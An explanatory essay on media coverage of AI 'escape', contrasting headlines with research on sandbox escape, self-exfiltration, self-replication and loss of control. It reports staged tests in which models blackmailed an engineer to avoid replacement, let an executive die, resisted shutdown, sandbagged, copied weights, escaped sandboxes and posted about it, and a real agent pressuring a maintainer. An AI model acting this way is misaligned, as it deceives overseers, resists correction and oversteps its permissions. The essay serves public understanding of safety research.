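# How Media Portrayals of AI Escape Shape Public and Policymaker Threat Models

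## What the news calls escape and what researchers mean

News reports, podcasts and interviews about artificial intelligence often describe a system as having escaped, gone rogue or broken free. Most people, including most lawmakers, will never read the technical paper behind such a story, so the wording can decide what kind of danger they picture. For example, ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (July 2026), a story by Associated Press reporters, opens with an AI system that "breaks free of human control and acts on its own". The story was about an incident in which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing models that got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

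Someone who read only that opening could picture at least four different events. The program might have accessed computers that its developer meant to keep off limits. It might have copied itself somewhere new. Copies might be running on their own, week after week, where no one can reach them. Or people might have lost all ability to stop the system. These events differ in how likely they are, how much harm they do and what would prevent them, and researchers use separate names for them.

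### Four events behind one phrase

A model is the trained program at the core of a product like ChatGPT. When developers connect a model to tools such as a web browser, so that its output carries out actions, they call the result an agent. They usually test agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. In a sandbox escape, the model's actions reach systems beyond that environment. Suppose a model is working on a programming exercise in a sandbox with no internet connection, and one of its requests reaches a bookshop's live website. That is a sandbox escape, but the model still runs on the developer's machines, and the developer can still turn them off.

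For the model itself to leave, its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would have to move. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Self-exfiltration means that a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control, such as a storage account in a stranger's name. Shutting down the original would then no longer get rid of the model, although the copy would do nothing until it was run. A person who stole the weights would create much the same problem.

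In self-replication, a model sets up further working copies of itself. To keep operating independently, these copies need continued access to computing power, so they must run on somebody's machines, and somebody has to pay for the electricity. For example, a copy might rent a server, start another copy there, and still be running a month after the developer switched off the original.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer adequately constrain or correct an AI system. It can happen without any of the events above. For example, the operators of software that directs a region's electricity supply might find that their corrections have no effect and that switching the software off would black out the hospitals. This would be a loss of control even though the software was never in a sandbox and its weights never moved. A sandbox escape can also happen without loss of control,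 as when an engineer ends it within the hour by stopping the run.

The press blurs these meanings of "escape". A photo caption in The Irish Times' *AI apes fiction as OpenAI and Anthropic models go rogue* (2026) describes models that "had escaped into the wider web", and The Washington Post's headline, *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026), also likens them to escaped animals. A reader could reasonably conclude that the models are now loose on the internet. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes models that "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet" and got into other companies' systems, which is a sandbox escape in the sense above.

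### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is what a model can do when someone asks or pushes it to. Propensity is how readily it does something in a given setting without being told to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains the difference with shutdown. One system might try to prevent its own shutdown without having access to any command that would work, which is propensity without capability. Another might block a shutdown competently when asked but never do so otherwise. A headline saying that AI "can" resist being turned off would be true of the second system, but readers wouldn't learn from it whether the system resists without being asked.

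Much of the evidence on both is about elicited behaviour, which researchers obtain by building a scenario to bring it out. The degree of elicitation varies. Researchers can order the behaviour, give no order but make a drastic act the only way to serve the assigned goal, or just observe ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes laboratory tests in which models received an instruction to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about having done so. These tests show that the models could do this under pressure, but they do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

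Dismissing the result because researchers staged it would be just as wrong. Carmakers stage crashes to learn what happens in real ones. If a model shows an ability when asked, a malicious user can ask for it too, and models sometimes face the same pressures in real work as in the laboratory.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, also makes test results harder to interpret. If a model's output changes whenever the setting looks like a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Bad behaviour is also weaker evidence if the model treats an implausible scenario as fiction.

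Escape stories also tend to give the AI a motive, usually a wish for freedom. Researchers consider less dramatic explanations, such as reward hacking and scheming. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. In a well-known example from OpenAI, a program playing a boat-racing game circled around collecting the same targets and never finished the course. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that differ from those the developers intend, whereas reward hacking requires no secrecy or long plan. Either could lead an agent to leave a sandbox, so the escape alone does not show which one caused it. Summerfield and colleagues concluded that research on scheming up to 2025 was too loose to support strong claims in either direction, with too many anecdotes and too few control conditions.

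### The chain from goal to harm

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, with which abilities, and under what conditions. A threat model for a burglary might describe a stranger using a ladder to climb through an open upstairs window of an empty house. Without the ladder, that burglary fails, though another one through the front door may not. The phrase "broke free" identifies a culprit but leaves out nearly all of the steps, abilities and conditions.

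The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors in loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity to do so. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, gives a nearly identical list in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026): a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Even when all three are present, a catastrophe requires further steps.

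The chain starts with a motive or a mistaken goal (G), which may come from faulty training or from a person who gives the system a bad instruction. The system needs the ability to act on that goal (A). It needs an opportunity (O), which depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, which channels it can reach and what it has permission to do; an agent with access to cloud computing has openings that a customer service chatbot lacks. Detection has to fail, or come too late (D). The activity has to persist when people try to end it (R, for "remains"). Finally, serious harm has to follow (H). The probability that all six hold is

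P(G, A, O, D, R, H) = P(G) × P(A | G) × P(O | G, A) × P(D | G, A, O) × P(R | G, A, O, D) × P(H | G, A, O, D, R)

where the upright bar means "given". So the fourth factor is the chance that detection fails, given that a system with a bad goal, the ability and an opening already exists. Nothing in the formula is special to AI. It is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any six events.

It is useful because of the "given" parts. Someone who estimates the six links as if they were independent will probably get too low an answer, because the links tend to strengthen each other. For example, a more capable agent is often also harder to monitor. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In its experiment, agents did legitimate office and engineering tasks in a simulation. The experiment varied whether the agent's working record still contained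 the list of forbidden actions, and whether a forbidden action was technically possible. Neither a missing list nor an available forbidden action had much effect alone, so testing them one at a time would have suggested little reason to worry. When the list was missing and a forbidden action was possible, agents overstepped their authority in 62% of runs across ten kinds of work. Restoring the list brought that to zero, even though the forbidden action was still possible.

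Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, applies the same logic to a short part of the chain. On any given attempt, the chance of an escape is the chance that the agent tries something outside its permitted scope, multiplied by the chance that the action takes effect. Bouke warns against assigning one factor to the agent and the other to its surroundings, because what an agent tries depends partly on what the environment offers and what it has already blocked. Allowing an agent more attempts can never lower the total chance of an escape.

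Because no factor can exceed one, the product can't exceed its smallest factor. A demonstration of ability therefore settles little, since the other five factors are still unknown, and a writer who moves straight from ability to catastrophe has assumed them. False reassurance comes from the opposite mistake, which is to assume that a link that failed to hold once, usually because somebody noticed in time, will never hold. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI objected to this reading of the July intrusion, finding that stopping it was "no assurance that humans can reliably keep AI agents under control".

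The chain also describes only one route to loss of control. Societies might hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, even if no system has a misaligned goal and there is nothing for a monitor to detect. Researchers call this passive loss of control, and it needs its own threat model.

### Competing definitions of loss of control

Experts disagree about what the last stage of the chain must look like to count as "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose systems coming to "operate outside of anyone's control", with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this left it unclear whether a very expensive recovery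 would count, which it does under the 2026 definition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the "no clear path" wording and expressly includes passive loss, which the safety report's chapter on loss of control sets aside.

The report's definition sets a high bar, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts it to reserve emergency planning for catastrophic cases. The UN panel's definition is broader. It requires only that humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, even if the condition is brief and harms no one. Ying and colleagues go further and count any unauthorised action that has an effect outside the agent, but not one that the agent only considers or that a safeguard blocks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that, on a loose enough reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails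 has produced a loss of control.

People can honestly disagree about whether loss of control has already happened because they define it differently. Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent that deleted a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This clearly counts as loss of control under Ying and colleagues' definition. It arguably counts under the panel's, since the operator could not rely on directing the agent. It falls well short of the international report's, because regaining control was simple. The title of Booth's TIME article, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), is accurate on the narrowest technical test but hard to reconcile with the international report's definition, since OpenAI stopped the runs and quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible.

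Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed meaning for "loss of control", alarms over small failures will lead people to ignore later warnings. They propose grading events by severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that is difficult to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in human extinction. They concede that the boundaries are inexact, but a reporter who added one of these three words would tell readers more than one who wrote only "rogue".

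Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think discussions of loss of control start in the wrong place because they rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence lose some of their ability to reach just verdicts, and research journals overwhelmed by fake submissions lose some of their ability to do their work, though no AI system has escaped in either case. This definition covers harms that escape stories miss, and it makes people specify who has lost control and over what. But it is so broad that, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge, the potential for loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time. That makes it a poor basis for deciding when to raise an alarm. It is more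 useful for checking whether existing warnings focus on the right things.

### From the test to the statute

A claim about escape usually starts with a test or an incident. The people who ran the test or cleaned up after the incident write a technical report. For a new model, this is often the system card, which the developer publishes at release to describe the model's tests and risks. Journalists and podcast hosts then work from that report or someone else's summary of it, and qualifications such as "when told to" or "in a simulation" can get lost.

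Coverage can also add claims through anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human traits such as wanting, deciding or fearing. ABC News carried the statement that OpenAI's technology "apparently decided on its own" to target Hugging Face. The word "decided" supplied the first link in the chain by attributing the choice of target to the technology, although the public did not know what prompt the models had received, as Booth noted a day later. The audience remembers a sentence or two. Legislators are part of that audience, and when they write a definition into law, they have to choose which of these events it covers.

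## Staged tests of blackmail and escape, and how they were reported

Many of the best-known stories about AI blackmail and escape come from safety tests. To judge a test result, readers need to know what instructions the model had, what else it could have done, and how many runs any percentage is based on. News stories often include some of this information, but it rarely fits in a headline.

Developers have since replaced the models tested in 2024 and 2025, and newer Claude models no longer blackmail anyone in the most famous scenario.

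### Apollo Research's tests of o1

In December 2024 Apollo Research published tests of OpenAI's o1 and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. One test used the kind of "at all costs" order that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the model received a goal, such as making public transport more efficient. It then came across evidence that its developers wanted something different, and information about an unethical step it could take, such as disabling oversight. The models sometimes took that step.

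In another test, a model with the goal of advancing mathematical research read that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It scored worse than it did without that warning, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. This experiment is the better of the two because the researchers could compare results with and without the warning.

Apollo called its paper *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. "Capable" is fair, since even an occasional success establishes a capability. But the abstract also describes models that "readily engage in such behaviours". That is a claim about propensity, and test runs that included an "at all costs" order can't support it.

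Summerfield and colleagues complain that the press often reports claims of scheming "with great fanfare" and with references to Skynet, the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. That comparison suggests a machine with its own grudge against people, whereas in Apollo's transport test, researchers gave the models a goal and a written order.

### Claude Opus 4 and the engineer's affair

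The blackmail story dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released its AI model Claude Opus 4. In the system card, Anthropic described tests in which the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and could read the company's emails. The emails implied that a new AI system would soon replace the model, and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, Anthropic told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

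Claude Opus 4 often responded by threatening to reveal the affair. The famous figure, 84% of runs, comes from a variant in which the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing the model's values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the new system had different values. Anthropic did not report the higher rate or the number of runs behind the 84%.

Anthropic designed the scenario to leave the model only two options: blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, the model strongly preferred milder ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Anthropic described extreme acts such as blackmail as "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier models.

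"Rare" and "84%" are consistent. The percentage describes what happened in one scenario, while "rare" covers all the situations that Anthropic tried, so neither can substitute for the other. Similarly, few people leave buildings through a first-floor window, but most would if the building were on fire and the stairs were gone.

The system card also reported that in a few fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 copied its weights to an outside server, which would be escape in the stricter sense (self-exfiltration) if it happened for real. Anthropic generally saw this only when the model was about to undergo extremely harmful retraining and could send the weights to an organisation set up to handle them safely. In one example, the model had found evidence that its creators would retrain it to do military work for the Wagner militia.

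The model was much more likely to continue an escape than to begin one. When told that it had already copied itself out of Anthropic's systems, it generally continued setting itself up. Anthropic attributed this to excessive deference to instructions, and judged that its own security would stop a real attempt by a model with this level of ability.

Journalists reported the blackmail result in very different ways. Semafor's headline, *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025), included the most important condition, that the test was simulated. Axios' headline the same day, *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), accurately described a capability, but only people who read on would learn that the emails were fictional. Fortune (2025) called the test "fictional and highly contrived" in the body of its story and explained that the model had been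 denied ethical options. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* reported both the instruction about long-term consequences and the variant that produced the 84%, which shows that even a short news story could include these details.

The most misleading headline was PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail*, though each half of it was accurate. It combined the 84% with an outside verdict that the model "engages in strategic deception more than any other frontier model". That verdict came from Apollo Research, which had tested an early snapshot, a version of the model saved partway through training, and advised against deploying it. Anthropic thought the snapshot's severe deference to harmful instructions explained most of Apollo's findings, and later reported that it had largely fixed this deference, partly by restoring a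 training dataset it had accidentally left out. The headline therefore made a fault in an unfinished version look like a second finding about the released one.

### Sixteen models and one executive

A month later Anthropic and outside researchers published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes the set-up. Each model had a mission to promote American industrial competitiveness at a fictional company. It then read emails revealing that the company was adopting a "global perspective", that a new version would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. The researchers also closed off the obvious alternatives, for instance by telling the models that decision makers were unavailable and wouldn't change their minds anyway.

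A run counted as blackmail only if it passed two checks. Another AI model had to judge that the message was attempted blackmail, and an automatic text search had to find the right email address and threatening words. All 16 models blackmailed the executive in at least some runs. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave rates for five of them:

| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
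|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

These are percentages of runs in this scenario, and neither article gave the number of runs. Nolan called 79% the lowest rate, but it may be the lowest only among the five. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, "many" of the models blackmailed consistently, which implies that others did so less often. Nolan also wrote that the models had taken "the same test" as Claude Opus 4 in May. The two scenarios were similar but the tests were separate, which is why the same model's rate is 84% in some stories and 96% in others.

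The study also included runs without a threat to the model or its goals. In those, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception. This comparison shows that the pressure in the scenario produced the blackmail, and that the models didn't threaten executives whenever they found a secret.

Nolan's full headline kept that condition, giving the rate for models whose "goals or existence is threatened". The article also quoted the researchers' warning that they had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm". Other coverage moved further from the test, such as Urbain's (2025) story for the news agency AFP, which ended with a proposal for "holding AI agents legally responsible" for accidents and crimes.

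In a more extreme part of the study, the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and a majority did. The researchers called this set-up "extremely contrived". Salib (2025) brought it to policy readers in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, an article for the legal and national security site Lawfare. Salib mentioned simulations in the line beneath the title, but the phrase "to Save Itself" is a harder problem because it presents self-preservation as the cause. The result alone can't show that, because the models faced both replacement and a conflict between their assigned goal and the executive's plans, as Nolan reported.

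The assigned goal seems to have mattered. The software developer Simon Willison noticed that the instructions in some experiments included "Your primary goal is to serve American interests". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later included an example in which a model, before turning to blackmail, wrote that decommissioning would end its ability to serve those interests. Such text may not reflect what drives a model's output, but taken at face value, it describes a model pursuing the goal it was given, with survival as a means to that end.

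The drama was partly deliberate. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce results for policymakers that were "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This doesn't make the results false, but it does mean that the press didn't add all of the drama. A lawmaker may remember the affair, which was chosen to be memorable, but not that the test closed off the alternatives.

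*Good Models, Bad Choices* ended with the opposite message, treating the results as "corner cases rather than significant issues" because nobody had seen such behaviour in real use. That was too reassuring, because few AI agents in mid-2025 had the access to email and files that the scenario assumed, so the absence of real cases was weak evidence. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that a real case has since occurred. An autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained a widely used piece of software, to pressure him into accepting a contribution he had rejected.

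### Palisade Research's shutdown tests

Stories about AI that "refuses to die" draw on a different experiment. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model was told in a message that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still went on to answer later problems. Some models sometimes prevented the shutdown even when explicitly told not to interfere.

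*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but notes that most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It also distinguishes the claim about current systems from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The phrase "AI refuses to die" covers both claims, although the maths test supports the one about current systems far better.

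Summerfield and colleagues offer a less dramatic reading of shutdown tests in general. A model told both to finish its work and to shut down has to disobey one of those orders. They compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert while informing it that another is better. Nobody would call the model a threat to humanity if its answers went back and forth between the two. The comparison fits best when the two orders conflict, and less well for the runs in which the model had clear instructions to allow the shutdown.

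### Mythos Preview and the email in the park

In April 2026 the news was about an actual sandbox escape. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described testing an earlier version of the model inside a secured sandbox. A simulated user told the model to try to escape and to find a way to message the researcher running the test. The model gained broad internet access from a system that should have reached only a few services, and it emailed the researcher, who was eating a sandwich in a park. Then, without being asked, it posted details of its success on several websites that were hard to find but open to the public.

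Because the model was told to escape, its success was evidence of capability. Anthropic described the posting, which was evidence of propensity, as the more concerning part. Both come from a single reported episode, so they don't show how often the model would do either. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that the model had shown no ability to reach its own weights, which were on a separate system, or any internal company service. In a harder test by outside evaluators, the model found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. Its earlier escape therefore depended on the particular sandbox as well as on the model's ability.

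The same document includes another finding that bears more directly on what the model does unprompted. During training, the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that would let it shortcut its task. It tried this in about one in 2,000 training episodes and succeeded in about one in 10,000. In every case that Anthropic observed, it used the access only to complete the task, which makes this a form of reward hacking.

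Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain how both could be true, it compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on far more dangerous climbs. A headline that reported only half of this assessment would be accurate but could mislead readers.

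Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) opened with the model reaching the internet "without authorisation" and mentioned in its second paragraph that the model had been told to escape. Futurism reported the most important detail, that the model had not been told to post publicly. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the Tech Newsday story among its reports on the model. Anyone using such a catalogue to count escapes would need to check which ones were requested.

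*Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, a guide from the software company Vellum, badly garbled the story. It said the model had been asked to help plan an event and had emailed a real park's administration to reserve space. It kept only the park, the sandwich and the email from the original. The guide described the sandbox escape correctly, as a separate incident.

AI models can also escape without being told to. Later in 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

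### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues think that much of this research repeats the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. By the late 1970s many researchers believed that apes were close to mastering language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

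The first parallel is a reliance on anecdotes. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 became famous for trying to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit and falsely telling him it was blind. Fewer people heard that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing because the model couldn't.

Summerfield and colleagues also object to missing control conditions and loose measurements. They cite a study in which models cheated at chess. *Good Models, Bad Choices* reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the file holding the positions of the pieces in 88% of games. Summerfield and colleagues say it tried to rewrite the board in 74%. The difference may come from the study's definition of a hack, which included moves that were merely unexpected, as a bad player's moves often are.

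The third complaint is that researchers lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. If a model is told to pursue a goal at all costs and then acts unethically to achieve it, it may just be following instructions. A theory would have to specify in advance which results would show scheming and which would show obedience.

Finally, Summerfield and colleagues criticise anthropomorphic language, which they call "mentalistic". They counted 137 uses of "pretend" and related words in one paper. They prefer to compare a model to an actor, whose willingness to betray friends on stage reveals little about their behaviour at home. Here the anthropomorphic language came from researchers, though people often blame journalists for it. Nolan, for example, accurately quoted the 16-model study's claim that models "calculated it as the optimal path".

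These criticisms apply to some tests more than others. The Mythos Preview episode is an anecdote, but the 16-model study reports rates and includes runs without a threat, which are the kind of control condition that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. The study is still open to the criticism that its scenario left the models no decent option.

Summerfield and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to worry about scheming, and they want better experiments because the risk may be serious. They don't claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. They also concede a weakness in the analogy with chimpanzees, which stayed the same while researchers argued about them. AI models improve every few months, so a perfectly controlled study might arrive too late to be useful.

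Other researchers defend extreme scenarios as a way to find failures early. Lynch and colleagues describe their staged cases as "early warning signs" that developers should study before giving agents more authority. This is a good reason to run such tests, but it doesn't justify quoting their failure rates as though they described ordinary use. Summerfield and colleagues similarly argue that the severity of a possible harm shouldn't lower the standard of evidence for deciding whether a model is scheming.

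### What later models do on the same tests

The early-warning argument has since gained some support, because the blackmail test exposed a fault that Anthropic could work on. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed the executive in the test from the 16-model study, whereas Claude Opus 4 had done so in up to 96% of runs. A story that presents the 96% figure as true of current Claude models is therefore out of date.

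The perfect scores should also be read with caution. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. The scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence, since Anthropic didn't train them on such scenarios. Even so, the newer models' training text may have included accounts of the blackmail study, and they may recognise the set-up.

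A score of zero is also weaker evidence when there are few runs. If a model blackmailed nobody in 100 runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out other situations in which Claude would take harmful action.

Lynch and colleagues looked for such situations in mid-2026, using newer models from six developers. In one scenario, a model worked as a research agent on a fictional project it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in one of 20. The other ten models never did in a combined 200 runs, although most of them sometimes interfered and told the team.

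With only 20 runs, a count of 11 is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues reported uncertainty ranges like this and warned that they had searched for scenarios in which models would fail. They had developed this scenario largely against Gemini 3.1 Pro and one Claude model, so a low rate for another model may mean only that nobody had found a scenario in which it would fail.

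### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to explain why the earlier models had blackmailed people. They considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded it, or whether it had spread from training for other abilities. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and included no examples of a model using tools to act by itself. In an unfamiliar role, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text.

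Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the scenario as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continued it as an AI character might. They wrote that it had "most likely learned these expectations" from science fiction.

They offer two main pieces of evidence. First, in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as though its safety training applied to one character. But the rate was still high when the AI was called Claude. Second, they trained models on new stories about AIs that behave well, together with documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

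The second result shows that good stories help, but it doesn't show that bad stories caused the bad behavior, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. The behavior could also come from other kinds of text. Summerfield and colleagues point out that training text is full of human schemes to deceive people and gain power, and a model could learn from crime novels how to use an incriminating email. Research papers may also contribute. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because it had trained on transcripts from Anthropic's published research.

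A proper test would train the same model from scratch with and without the suspect text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with small models, which had to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios. The results for questions closely related to the added documents, and for a separate set that the documents didn't cover, were as follows:

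| Training text | Bad choices, related questions | Bad choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI made the models choose better, which supports the idea that models learn how an AI behaves from what people write about AI. That text includes news coverage, so stories about blackmailing chatbots could in principle affect later chatbots. But adding more documents about bad AI had only a small effect, and none on the separate questions. After the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, the model trained on the extra documents did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

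The experiment also can't isolate the effect of fiction, because Tice and colleagues removed research and journalism about AI along with the novels. To test Anthropic's explanation directly, researchers would have to remove only the stories about evil AI from the training data, train a much larger model, and put it through the blackmail scenario. Comparing it with a second model trained without human crime stories would show whether it matters that the stories are about AI.

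The headlines stated the cause with more certainty than the research did. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) omitted the qualifier "most likely". Ars Technica quoted the qualifier in its article, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, but that headline also emphasized fiction. Neither headline mentioned the gap in safety training, which Kutasov and colleagues considered largely responsible. The omission matters for anyone deciding how to respond, because a company can fix its safety training but nobody can withdraw the science fiction already published.

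## What measurements in 2026 show about copying, deception and evasion

The blackmail tests show what some models will do under pressure, which is mostly evidence about the start of the chain from goal to harm. In 2026 researchers also measured later links, including whether a model can set up copies of itself and whether a monitor would notice an escape. Readers are likely to misunderstand what some of the most quoted numbers measure.

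### Copying and replication

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a benchmark that divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or on nine when AISI used the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

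That December, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on research into more than 30 models. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), models could sometimes underperform on purpose when prompted, but there was no evidence yet that they did so, or replicated themselves, spontaneously.

RepliBench had tested the parts of replication separately. In May 2026, Palisade Research, which had also run the shutdown tests, combined several of those parts in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An agent had to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there, along with the software and instructions the copy needed to keep operating. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. A successful copy could go on to attack another machine. According to The Decoder's *AI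 agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, one agent left copies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and the success rate had risen from 6% to 81% in a year.

The 81% is the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in copying the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, rather than its own. Only the runs in which Qwen copied Qwen were self-replication in the strict sense, and they succeeded less often, at 6% to 19% for one version and 33% for a smaller one. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* described models "copying their own parameters", which is true of Qwen but not of Opus 4.6, the model with the highest score.

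To replicate itself, Claude would first have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems, a step Palisade's test skipped. Palisade also supplied target computers with known kinds of security weakness and enough computing power to run the copy. The smaller Qwen model needed only one A100, a specialised data-centre chip, but few office computers contain one.

However, an agent that takes over somebody else's computer doesn't have to pay for it or pass an identity check, so Palisade's agents could avoid two of the obstacles in RepliBench. An agent that can spread an open model is also dangerous even if that model isn't its own. Outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using such agents than about an AI running out of control. Criminals would supply the harmful goal themselves, so evidence that models rarely replicate spontaneously is not very reassuring.

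Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) quoted the researchers' view that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". That fairly describes what Qwen did in the test, but it doesn't mean that Claude or GPT has copied itself out of its developer's data centre.

### How often models overstep

Ability matters less if a model rarely uses it without permission. In November 2026, Anthropic reported how often its models used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, compared with 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

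Later that month, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an Anthropic test of this kind. Siren gives a model a routine task in a flawed sandbox and places something that would help with the task, such as a file or a password, outside it. The task may sound urgent, but the model has no instruction or permission to leave. A stronger sandbox surrounds the flawed one, so no real system is at risk.

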